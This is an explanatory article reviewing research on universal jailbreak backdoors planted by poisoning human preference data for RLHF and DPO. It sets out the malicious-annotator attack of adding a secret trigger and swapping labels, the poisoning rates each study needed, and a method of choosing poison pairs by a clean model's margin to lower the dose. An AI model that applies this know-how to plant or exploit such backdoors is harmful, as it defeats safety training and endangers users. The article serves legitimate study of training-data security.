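# Universal jailbreak backdoors from poisoned human feedback: how much poison is needed and who could supply it

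## How human feedback trains a model, and what it means to poison it

A universal jailbreak backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a language model during training. When a secret word appears in a prompt, the model complies with harmful requests of any kind. Without the word, it behaves like any other safety-trained model. The attack is possible because developers use judgements from large numbers of people to teach models to refuse harmful requests, and they cannot vouch for all of those people.

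An annotator on such a project writes prompts that might draw a harmful answer out of a chatbot, reads two candidate answers, and marks the better one. An honest annotator marks the refusal as better. A malicious one adds the same secret word to each of her harmful prompts and marks the harmful answer as better. The developer pools her judgements with everybody else's and trains on all of them. If the attack works, the finished model refuses harmful requests unless they contain that word, and she, or anyone she tells, can use it on the public product. Rando and Tramèr (2023) proposed and tested this attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*.

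### From text prediction to preference pairs

In the first stage, pre-training, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a very large body of text, much of it scraped from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not yet answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on the later stages, which developers call post-training, stresses this at the outset.

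Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For each prompt $x$ and example answer $y$, training lowers the loss $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model $\pi$ gives to $y$ after seeing $x$. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic version of the full post-training process, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. For SFT, the team trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers from about 40 contractors.

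People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, so the next stage collects preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and picked between two answers at every turn. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, so the other answer was treated as the better one in training. The core dataset held 42,000 harmlessness comparisons and 44,000 helpfulness comparisons.

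In that set-up, the person who wrote the prompt also judged the answers. Rando and Tramèr base their threat model (a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change) on this arrangement. Their annotator controls both the prompt, where the secret word goes, and the label. They note that a developer could have different people write the prompts and label the answers, which Bai and colleagues had not tried. InstructGPT came closer to this split, since most of its prompts came from OpenAI's customers and contractors did the ranking.

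### The reward model

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model writes, and no workforce could supply hundreds of thousands of them on demand. Developers therefore train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. The link between comparisons and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

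The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for the prompt $x$. On the right, $r(x,y)$ is the score of an answer, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and adding ten to every score doesn't change the probability.

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, $\phi$, until the recorded choices look as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising

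$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the set. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers at a time and trained on every pair within the ranking. One ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so a single dishonest task can put many poisoned pairs into the data.

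### Reinforcement learning with PPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the SFT model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes answers that score better than expected more likely. No human labels anything at this stage. InstructGPT's version ran on 31,000 bare prompts. The objective is

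$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training (the "policy"), $\theta$ is its parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ now supplies only prompts, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they drift apart, and the coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly this drift is penalized. The reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data, so without such a penalty the policy can learn to produce odd text that happens to score well.

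The KL penalty is sometimes very weak. Bai and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.001, and the KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1. They suspected it was unnecessary. The KL penalty alone is therefore not a reason to expect PPO to resist poisoning.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Training a reward model and then running PPO is laborious. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to get from preference pairs to a finished model in one step, now known as DPO. Their starting point is that the PPO objective above has an exact solution on paper. The best possible policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling factor, $Z(x)$, is a sum over every possible answer to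 the prompt, which is far too expensive to compute. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is an implicit score, $s_\theta$, which comes from the model in training itself:

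$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The loss then needs no separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the reward model's loss, with the score replaced by a measure of how much more likely the answer has become since SFT. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL penalty remains implicitly in the reference model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) used $\beta = 0.2$ on 9,369 safety pairs. At that setting, a gap of 2 between the implicit scores means that the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Spread over answers of a hundred tokens, that is a shift of roughly 10% per token.

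Current recipes often chain these methods. The Tülu 3 recipe, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) follows, runs SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning in which a fixed rule checks the answer to a maths problem or compliance with a formatting instruction. GRPO, a common algorithm for this last stage, compares several answers to one prompt and, as *WildTrace* (2026) notes, does without the critic, the extra network that PPO uses to estimate expected reward. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that poisoned preference data cannot enter GRPO with rule-based rewards, because this stage uses no preference labels. An attacker can still poison the data for the earlier SFT and DPO stages.

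### What a swapped label teaches

Suppose the reward model gives a refusal a score of 2 and a harmful answer a score of 0. It predicts that an annotator will pick the refusal 88% of the time. If the annotator does, the loss on this pair is $-\log\sigma(2)$, about 0.13. If the annotator swaps the labels, the gap between the scores enters with the opposite sign and the loss is $-\log\sigma(-2)$, about 2.13. Each pair changes the gap in proportion to the probability the model gave to the choice opposite the label. That probability is 0.12 for the correctly labeled pair and 0.88 for the swapped one, so the swapped pair has about seven times the effect.

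Swapping labels at random doesn't reverse the reward model's preference for refusals, because honest pairs outnumber the swapped ones. If an attacker swaps 5% of all labels at random, the share of pairs that favor the refusal falls from 88% to about 84%. A reward model that fits these data exactly still scores the refusal higher, by about 1.7 instead of 2.

Now let the attacker swap labels only where the secret word stands in the prompt. Ordinary prompts keep their honest labels, and for them the best-fitting gap is still 2. Honest annotators have no reason to type the word, so every pair that contains it carries a swapped label, however few such pairs there are. For those the best-fitting gap is −2. The reward model can satisfy both groups at once by treating the word as a switch. Rando and Tramèr write this aim as two inequalities, given here with $t$ for the trigger:

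$$r_\phi(x, y_{\mathrm{safe}}) > r_\phi(x, y_{\mathrm{harmful}}), \qquad r_\phi(x+t,\, y_{\mathrm{safe}}) < r_\phi(x+t,\, y_{\mathrm{harmful}})$$

The arithmetic shows only that a switch fits the data best. Experiments are needed to show whether a model learns that switch from a handful of examples.

The attacker faces a second obstacle under PPO because she labelled answers for the reward model but does not choose what the policy writes afterwards. The policy must produce a harmful answer to a prompt containing the trigger before a high score can reinforce it, and a model that has already learned to refuse may seldom do so. Prompts with the trigger must also appear again during PPO. Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts, as Bai and colleagues did. But Bai and colleagues mixed 137,000 of those prompts with 369,000 written by a language model, and a similar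 mix would cut the share of triggered prompts to about a quarter of what it was in the preference data.

DPO trains the model directly on the labelled pairs, so a poisoned pair raises the probability of the harmful answer it contains. At the first step the model is identical to the reference model, so every pair, honest or poisoned, has a loss of 0.69 and the same weight. The weights later diverge because, as Rafailov and colleagues show, DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the model currently orders it. Once honest pairs have taught the model to refuse, any poisoned pairs it has not yet learned get more weight.

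### Backdoors, triggers and rates

A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or some other feature of the text. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned examples as a share of a stated dataset, so its meaning depends on which dataset is used. Sanderson and colleagues used 24,500 supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples, of which 4,500 taught refusal, and they counted poison as a share of the refusals. Their rate of 2% therefore means 90 examples, which is under 0.4% of the SFT data.

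The attack success rate is the share of triggered test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wants. Those 90 examples raised it above 90% when Sanderson and colleagues tested the model straight after SFT. Without the trigger, the rate was near zero. This comparison is needed because a model that complies with harmful requests all the time has lost its safety training, which is a different and much more visible fault than a backdoor.

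Backdoors also differ in reach. A universal jailbreak backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests of any kind, including kinds absent from the poison, while a narrow one works only for one topic, entity or fixed output. The best-known early example in instruction-following models is narrow. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) added poisoned examples to the SFT data of Tk-Instruct, a family of open models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, to make the model treat any text that mentioned a chosen name as positive. With 100 mislabelled examples in a training set of roughly 5,000, the 3-billion-parameter model misjudged 92.8% of negative texts containing the name, across thirteen classification tasks not seen in training. With 100 correctly labelled poisoned examples, the figure was still 55.6%. In a second experiment,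 the chosen name cut the model's average output to two characters on tasks such as summarising and answering questions.

The backdoor of Wan and colleagues spread widely across tasks, but it was narrow in that it only ever produced a positive verdict or gibberish. Anyone who writes about the chosen name sets it off without knowing it, whereas a jailbreak trigger is useful to people who know the secret.

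Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning SFT alone, in their set-up, gave no backdoor that carried over to unseen prompts and topics, and they credit PPO with the generalisation they saw from poisoned human feedback. But in 2026 Sanderson and colleagues reported an SFT backdoor that worked on harmful questions held out of training. This makes it hard to draw a firm line between narrow backdoors from poisoned SFT data and universal ones from poisoned feedback. Their backdoor does well more than trigger a fixed output, but the result does not prove that it was universal, because new questions are an easier test than new kinds of harm.

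A backdoor is also distinct from an ordinary jailbreak, which happens at test time. In a jailbreak, someone with no access to training searches, by hand or with an optimisation program, for a prompt that exploits a weakness the finished model already has. A backdoor attacker creates the weakness by poisoning the training data, and afterwards needs only to add the trigger to a prompt. Rando and Tramèr compare the trigger to "sudo", the command that grants administrator rights on Unix computers. They also checked that their trigger had no effect on a model trained on clean data, since otherwise it would have been an ordinary jailbreak.

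Researchers broadly agree on these mechanics but disagree about how dangerous poisoning is. One view is that human feedback resists small doses of poison, since Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the preference data to get a universal backdoor through PPO. Another is that preference data is easy to poison, since Sanderson and colleagues needed 2% or less with DPO. A third view is that annotators are the wrong people to worry about, because anyone can publish a web page that ends up in pre-training data. The disagreement is about four questions: whether the share or the absolute number of poisoned examples decides the outcome, whether a backdoor survives later training, who can write into each kind of data, and whether the developer would notice.

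## The case that human feedback resists small amounts of poison

The evidence for robustness comes mainly from the study that introduced the attack, which Rando and Tramèr presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. They had to corrupt about one in twenty preference pairs to plant a universal jailbreak backdoor. They thought an attacker was unlikely to corrupt that many, and concluded that RLHF might be inherently robust to small amounts of poison.

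In the same experiments, a tenth of that amount of poison was enough to corrupt the reward model. The resistance appeared afterwards, when PPO was used to transfer the reward model's new preference to the chatbot, so the case for robustness depends on that step.

### How the experiment worked

Hiring a crowd of annotators would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr simulated dishonest annotators by altering existing data. They used the public "harmless-base" part of Anthropic's preference data, which holds about 42,500 training pairs collected by Bai and colleagues. In a random subset, ranging from 0.5% to 10% of the pairs, they added a secret word to the end of the prompt and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. Nobody had to write new harmful text, because an Anthropic model had already given every answer in the poisoned pairs to a real crowdworker.

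Rando and Tramèr then put the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, an open model family from Meta, through all three stages of training. For SFT, the models imitated the chosen answers from both the helpfulness and the harmlessness data, including the poisoned examples. For the reward model, they took an SFT model and trained it on the harmlessness pairs alone. For PPO, they ran one pass over the prompts from those pairs. To save compute, they used 7B reward models for both sizes of chatbot.

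Rando and Tramèr measured the two stages differently. For the reward model, they measured accuracy, which is the percentage of answer pairs where the model gives the higher score to the answer that the human annotator preferred. They computed it on about 2,200 held-out pairs, once with the prompts unchanged and once with the trigger added to every prompt.

A chatbot's free-form answers have no such key. For these, they had the model answer 224 held-out prompts with and without the trigger, and a separate reward model, trained on clean data, scored the answers for harmlessness. They deleted the trigger before scoring so that any difference had to come from the answers. This gives two distributions of scores, which overlap if the trigger does nothing and separate if it works. It does not give an attack success rate, and saying that a backdoor "emerges" at some dose means judging that the two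 distributions have visibly separated.

### Half a percent is enough for the reward model

The accuracies below, in percent, come from Rando and Tramèr. In the last two columns, the attacker chooses which pairs to poison, either the most harmful conversations in the data or only those about murder.

| Share of pairs poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, trigger | 7B, trigger, most harmful pairs | 7B, trigger, murder only |
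|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.3 | – | – |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 45.1 | 49.1 | 54.4 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 36.3 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 29.5 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 31.4 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 28.1 | 29.2 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 26.9 | – |

With 0.5% of the pairs (212) poisoned, the 7B reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts fell from 73.3% to 42.5%. (Rando and Tramèr write 0.05% for the 212 pairs in one passage, but their table has 0.5%, which is arithmetically correct.) The fall from 75% to 44% in their summary matches the average of the two model sizes.

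A reward model with no preference either way would score 50%. One that flipped every preference when the trigger was present would score about 26%, not 0%, because even a clean reward model agrees with the human label on only about 74% of pairs. So the 28.2% at a dose of 5% is an almost complete reversal, and the 42.5% at a dose of 0.5% is already about two thirds of the way there. Rando and Tramèr saw so little gain from going above 5% because there were hardly any preferences left to reverse.

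Without the trigger, the reward model's accuracy stayed near 74% at every amount of poison, so a developer who tested it on ordinary held-out pairs would have seen nothing wrong.

Accuracy measures only which answer the reward model scores higher, but PPO uses the scores themselves, so the size of the gap also matters. Rando and Tramèr compared the gap for each test pair with and without the trigger. In a clean reward model, the two gaps are positively correlated. The correlation became negative as they increased the share of poisoned data. Where the reward model had scored the harmless answer furthest above the harmful one, it scored the harmful one clearly higher once the trigger was added. A reward model poisoned at 5% therefore rewards harmful answers more strongly when the trigger is present than one poisoned at 0.5%, and the accuracy figures understate the difference.

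The attacker doesn't have to choose her examples carefully. Poisoning only the most harmful conversations did worse than random poisoning at 0.5%, better at 3%, and about the same at 5%. Restricting the poison to murder prompts gave a similar pattern. The table has one figure for each setting and no error ranges, and the 13B reward model's triggered accuracy rises slightly between 3% and 4%, so gaps of two or three points probably mean nothing. Rando and Tramèr conclude that all three strategies perform about equally well. Even poison confined to murder prompts reversed the reward model's preferences on test prompts about other topics.

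The choice of trigger also doesn't seem to matter. Six other strings, including a single character, a row of question marks and a meaningless jumble, gave much the same curves.

### The finished model holds out until 5%

After one pass of PPO, the chatbots trained on lightly poisoned data still gave harmless answers to prompts containing the trigger. The universal backdoor appeared in both model sizes when 5% of the data, or about 2,100 pairs, was poisoned, and it was stronger at 10%. On prompts without the trigger, the average harmlessness score stayed steady at every poisoning rate.

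PPO produced a universal backdoor at a 5% poisoning rate but not at 4%, even though the two 7B reward models had nearly the same accuracy on triggered pairs (28.2% at 5% and 30.4% at 4%). Reversing the reward model's preferences on those pairs is evidently not enough to produce the backdoor.

After 3% poison failed, Rando and Tramèr looked for changes that would make it work. Running PPO for two passes instead of one did, though the backdoor was weaker than the one at 5%. They take this as a sign that the share of poison matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees in training. The counts seem to support this, since the model saw the trigger about 2,550 times in two passes at 3% but only 2,100 times in one pass at 5%. However, the two runs also used different reward models, and the one poisoned at 3% was much less thoroughly reversed (38.2% against 28.2%), which alone could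 explain the weaker backdoor.

Limiting the poison to conversations about murder also worked at 3%. The chatbot complied with triggered requests about murder, but the effect carried over only weakly to other kinds of harm, even though the reward model had generalized to all of them. This narrow attack may have needed less poison because the poison was concentrated in a small part of the data. Rando and Tramèr give no result for murder-only poison at 10%, perhaps because the dataset doesn't contain that many conversations about murder. If so, poisoning 3% of the whole dataset meant corrupting at least three in ten of the murder conversations.

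Rando and Tramèr also added the helpfulness data to both the reward model's training and PPO, but the backdoor generalized no better. They had suspected that training for harmlessness alone might teach the model to refuse everything, which would leave no harmful answers for PPO to reward.

The answers are less alarming than a reader might infer from the scores. Many of the triggered answers consist of a few words of agreement with the request, which Rando and Tramèr list among their examples of poor output. They also caution that 7B models can supply little dangerous information. At the 10% dose, some untriggered replies to harmful requests were just an ellipsis. A harmlessness score can't distinguish these from good refusals, so the finding that clean behaviour survived applies to safety, not usefulness. Rando and Tramèr attribute the degenerate text to the brittleness of RLHF, and their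 unpoisoned chatbots also gave some curt non-answers.

At higher doses the attack clearly works. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find the hidden triggers in five poisoned 7B models. The organizers, who had run this attack before, poisoned the models at 25%, five times the minimum dose, "to ensure strong backdoors". Scored by a clean reward model, the answers averaged between 1.9 and 3.3 without the trigger and between −5.1 and −12.1 with it. The smallest of the five gaps is 7.6 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an annotator shown two answers that far apart would pick the safer one more than 99.9% of the time. Random strings also lowered the scores of all five models, in one case from 2.8 to −0.5, but without the same test on a clean model, it is hard to say how much of that comes from the poison.

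### Where the poison gets lost

Because of how RLHF is designed, the attacker no longer chooses or labels the answers during PPO, and can steer them only through the reward model she has corrupted. This is why Rando and Tramèr expected RLHF to be harder to poison than supervised fine-tuning.

A simplified case shows how large the handicap can be. Suppose that a triggered prompt has only two possible answers, a refusal and a harmful one, and that the model gives the harmful one with probability $p$. The poisoned reward model scores the harmful answer higher by an amount $g$. Reinforcement learning raises the average score, and the average push it gives to the log-odds of the harmful answer is

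$$g\,p\,(1-p)$$

If the model instead imitated the harmful answer directly, as in SFT, the push would be $1-p$. With $g=1$ and a model that gives the harmful answer half the time, the push is 0.25 from reward and 0.5 from imitation, so imitation is only twice as strong. If the model gives the harmful answer 1% of the time, the pushes are about 0.01 and 0.99, and imitation is a hundred times as strong. PPO rescales and clips its updates, so the factor of a hundred shouldn't be taken literally. But the reason for the gap still applies, since PPO has almost no harmful answers to reward when the model nearly always refuses.

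The rest of the data makes the attack even harder. At a poisoning rate of 5%, nineteen out of twenty prompts carry no trigger, and the reward model still favours refusal on those. As the chatbot learns to refuse harmful requests in general, it will also refuse the triggered ones unless it learns to treat them as an exception. The more consistently it refuses, the fewer chances it has to learn that exception.

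Rando and Tramèr attribute the threshold to two effects of a larger dose of poison. It makes the reward model more confident, which means a larger $g$ in the formula, and it puts more triggered prompts into PPO, which gives the chatbot more chances to produce a harmful answer and be rewarded for it. They did not test the two effects separately. One way to do so would be to take the reward model poisoned at 10% and run PPO with the trigger in only 1% of the prompts. If the backdoor still appeared, the reward model's confidence would be the limiting factor; otherwise, it would be the number of triggered prompts.

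Rando and Tramèr also hypothesize that RLHF may resist malicious labels because it already has to tolerate noisy ones, since human annotators often disagree. Bai and colleagues, for example, found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. But Rando and Tramèr's own numbers make the hypothesis look weak. If tolerance of noise protected RLHF, it should have protected the reward model, which is the part that learns from the labels. Yet 212 swapped pairs, which the trigger sets apart from ordinary noise, were enough to corrupt the reward model.

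A different kind of attack gives some support to the first explanation. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used no trigger. Its attack aimed to make the model mention a chosen entity, such as Coca-Cola or Shell, more often and with a chosen sentiment, positive or negative. The added poisoned pairs amounted to 1% of a large preference dataset built from Reddit votes and 4.6% of Anthropic's helpfulness data. The paper used best-of-N training instead of PPO. In this method, the model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the model learns to imitate it.

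Here reinforcement learning amplified the poison. In most of the experiments, one round was enough to double how often the model gave the answers the attacker wanted, and further rounds generally raised it more. This is what one would expect if jailbreak backdoors are hard to plant because the model gives too few harmful answers to reward. Baumgärtner and colleagues had also poisoned the SFT data, so their model already mentioned the entity occasionally, and no safety training taught it not to. If a model has a 1% chance of giving the wanted answer each time, 32 tries will produce at least one for more than a quarter of the prompts, and the poisoned reward model then only has to select it. Getting a model to praise a soft drink is much easier than getting it to comply with every harmful request, so the result is little help in estimating how much poison a universal backdoor needs. But it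 is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't filter out every kind of poison.

### Why they credit PPO with the universal backdoor

PPO makes the attack harder, but Rando and Tramèr believe it also makes the backdoor universal. To test this, they trained 7B models with SFT alone on the datasets poisoned at 5% and 10%, the rates at which the full attack works. The trigger did not make these models give harmful answers to unseen prompts and topics.

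Rando and Tramèr write in the paper that the comparison "confirms" that RLHF is responsible for the generalization. On their project page they present this as a hypothesis, which seems the better description. The full attack adds a reward model and PPO to SFT, and the experiment cannot show which of the two is responsible. With the murder-only poison, the reward model generalized very readily to other topics, but the chatbot did not. A reward model that generalizes therefore does not seem to be sufficient, and the chatbot may also need to be trained on many kinds of triggered prompts during PPO.

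The SFT comparison may also have been an unusually weak form of SFT poisoning. The model had only one answer from each pair to imitate. In a poisoned pair, this was the answer the original crowdworker had rejected, and with agreement at 63%, it was often probably not much worse than the other. Sanderson and colleagues, whose poisoned SFT examples did carry over to new harmful questions, replaced outright refusals with full compliance. Those examples demonstrate the harmful behavior far more clearly, which may be why 90 were enough when thousands were not enough in Rando and Tramèr's comparison. Rando and Tramèr's negative result is good evidence about mildly harmful answers taken from a preference dataset, but weaker evidence about SFT in general.

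### What the 5% depends on

The figure of 5% belongs to one pipeline, and several of its features could push the figure up or down in practice.

Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in PPO, and they call this assumption crucial. Without it, the attack would be harder. If a developer diluted the prompts with machine-written ones to the extent that Bai and colleagues did, poisoning 5% of the preference data would put the trigger into only about 1.4% of the PPO prompts. If the share in PPO is what matters, the attacker would then have to poison about 18% of the preference data to compensate. A developer who used entirely separate prompts for PPO would never show the chatbot the trigger at that stage, so the chatbot could not earn a reward for responding to it. Baumgärtner and colleagues found, in their own setting, that training the reward model and the language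 model on separate data made the attack less effective.

Rando and Tramèr also assume that nobody checks the labels, so a more careful developer would be harder to attack. Bai and colleagues spot-checked how well their crowdworkers wrote but did not filter them by the quality of their judgements. Checking labels is hard, however, because the dataset is supposed to contain harmful prompts, and honest people disagree so often that a single swapped label looks like an ordinary difference of opinion.

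The use of old data could make the attack look either harder or easier than it would be in practice. The answers in the poisoned pairs came mostly from Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model learned to favour harmful text of a kind that a 7B LLaMA-2 might never write. A real annotator would see answers from the developer's own models. She could look for prompts on which they misbehave and reward the harmful answers, which would ease the problem that seems to stop the attack at low doses. But a model that has already learned to refuse may give her two refusals, leaving her no harmful answer to mark as better. Bai and colleagues did send updated models to their crowdworkers about once a week, but only for the helpfulness task, so an attacker working on harmlessness would have seen almost only the early, less cautious models.

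Rando and Tramèr also note in a footnote that they left the poisoned examples in the SFT data "out of simplicity". They say that the attack works with clean SFT data too, but give no figures. An SFT model that has already imitated some harmful answers after the trigger will produce them more readily in PPO. If the attack relies on this, an annotator who can reach only the preference data would need to poison more than 5% of it. There is some reason to doubt that the attack works as well with clean SFT data, since Sanderson and colleagues later found that poisoning 5% of the preference pairs alone had almost no effect on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO.

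It is unclear whether model size affects how much poison an attacker needs. The backdoor took hold in the 7B and 13B chatbots at the same poisoning rate, but the larger is less than twice the size of the smaller, both were trained with a 7B reward model, and commercial models are much larger. Rando and Tramèr call for tests on larger models with better data and do not predict the results. Longer training clearly helps the attacker, as the second pass of PPO showed.

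Finally, the attack was very simple. Rando and Tramèr took existing conversations, mostly at random, added a word and swapped the labels. They acknowledge that working with a fixed dataset limited the strategies they could explore, and that they could not pick prompts to suit the model under attack. They showed that this attack fails at a 4% poisoning rate in their pipeline, but their results do not rule out a better attack that would succeed at that rate.

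## The case that preference data is easy to poison

Rando and Tramèr's threshold of 5% comes from one training method, PPO, and one simple way of making poison. It may not apply to methods such as DPO, where the attack does not depend on the model first producing a harmful answer for a corrupted reward model to reward.

The main evidence for this view comes from Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), who report in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* that poisoning 0.5% of the preference data is enough under DPO. They published a shorter version, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, at the AAAI conference. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which concludes a US government research programme on backdoored models, repeats their figure alongside the older one, giving around 5% for RLHF and as little as 0.5% for DPO.

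Most of the tenfold gap between the PPO and DPO figures comes from choosing the poisoned examples cleverly. Pathmanathan and colleagues found little difference between the two methods when the examples were chosen at random, so the figures don't show that DPO itself is ten times as easy to poison as PPO.

### Choosing the poison with a clean copy of the model

Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same harmlessness pairs as Rando and Tramèr and poisoned them in the same way. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with SFT and then DPO. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

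For each dose, they compared random poison with poison chosen by a score. To compute the score, the attacker first trains her own copy of the model with DPO on the clean data. She then works out, for every pair, how strongly this clean copy prefers the chosen answer to the rejected one:

$$m(x) = s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)$$

Here $s_\theta$ is DPO's implicit score. The attacker ranks all the pairs by this margin and poisons those at the top, where the clean copy assigns the highest probability to the original label.

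Pathmanathan and colleagues tested each poisoned model on 200 held-out prompts and measured harm in two ways. GPT-4 rated the triggered answers from 1 to 5, where 1 is a refusal, 3 is an answer that engages with the request without proper caution, and 5 is full compliance. A reward model trained on clean data also scored the answers with and without the trigger. The gap between those scores is near zero if the trigger does nothing and grows as the triggered answers become more harmful. The table gives both measures after five passes over the data.

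| Model and measure | Poison | 0.5% | 1% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 rating | random | 2.26 | 2.20 | 3.43 | 2.93 |
| | chosen | 3.42 | 3.46 | 4.24 | 4.32 |
| Llama 2 7B, reward gap | random | 0.08 | 0.36 | 3.02 | 4.26 |
| | chosen | 2.46 | 2.95 | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Mistral 7B, reward gap | random | 0.14 | 0.58 | 3.01 | 3.57 |
| | chosen | 1.62 | 4.57 | 6.22 | 6.85 |
| Gemma 7B, reward gap | random | −0.12 | 1.80 | 5.25 | 6.27 |
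| | chosen | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.98 | 7.23 |

### How well the 0.5% holds up

The headline result rests on Llama 2, where poisoning 0.5% of the data with selected pairs (212 of them) resulted in a GPT-4 rating of 3.42, practically the same as poisoning 4% at random. The attacker would therefore need one-eighth as much poison.

But a rating of 3.42 is well short of full compliance, and chosen poison at 4% reached 4.24. The ratings are also noisy. Random poison scored lower at 5% than at 4%, so differences of half a point can probably arise by chance. On the other measure, the reward gap, chosen poison at 0.5% did somewhat worse than random poison at 4% (2.46 against 3.02). On Mistral and Gemma, its gap was only about half that of random poison at 4%.

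The result also depends on long training. After two passes, Llama 2 with 0.5% of chosen poison had a GPT-4 rating of 2.09, compared with 1.99 with random poison, so the backdoor had barely begun to form. By then it had formed on Gemma but not at all on Mistral. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a smaller $\beta$ made the attack more effective, because it lets the model move further from the reference model. They used 0.1 for their main results.

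A claimed dose of 1% is easier to defend. After five passes, chosen poison at 1% roughly matched random poison at 4% on Llama 2 and Gemma and clearly beat it on Mistral. Choosing the examples therefore cut the required dose to about a quarter on all three models, from 1,700 pairs to 425, which is still a large advantage for an attacker.

### Why some examples count more than others

In supervised training, the text that the model learns from is fixed in advance, so an attacker can estimate what each example will do to the model. DPO is supervised in this sense. Each training step changes the parameters in proportion to

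$$\beta\,\underbrace{\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_l)-s_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]}_{\text{direction}}$$

averaged over the pairs. The direction makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The weight is large when the model currently orders the pair wrongly. If the attacker swaps a pair on which a clean model has a margin of 4, that model gives the swapped pair a weight of 0.98. A pair with no margin has a weight of 0.5, and one with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.12.

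This arithmetic explains part of the advantage, but probably not all of it. The weight cannot exceed 1, so a pair counts at most twice as much as a neutral one, and at the start of DPO every pair has the same weight. The content of the pairs likely matters too. A clean reward model disagrees with the human label on about a quarter of these pairs, and an attacker who swaps labels at random will often reward an answer that is no more harmful than the other. The pairs with the largest margins are more likely to contrast a clear refusal with a clearly harmful answer.

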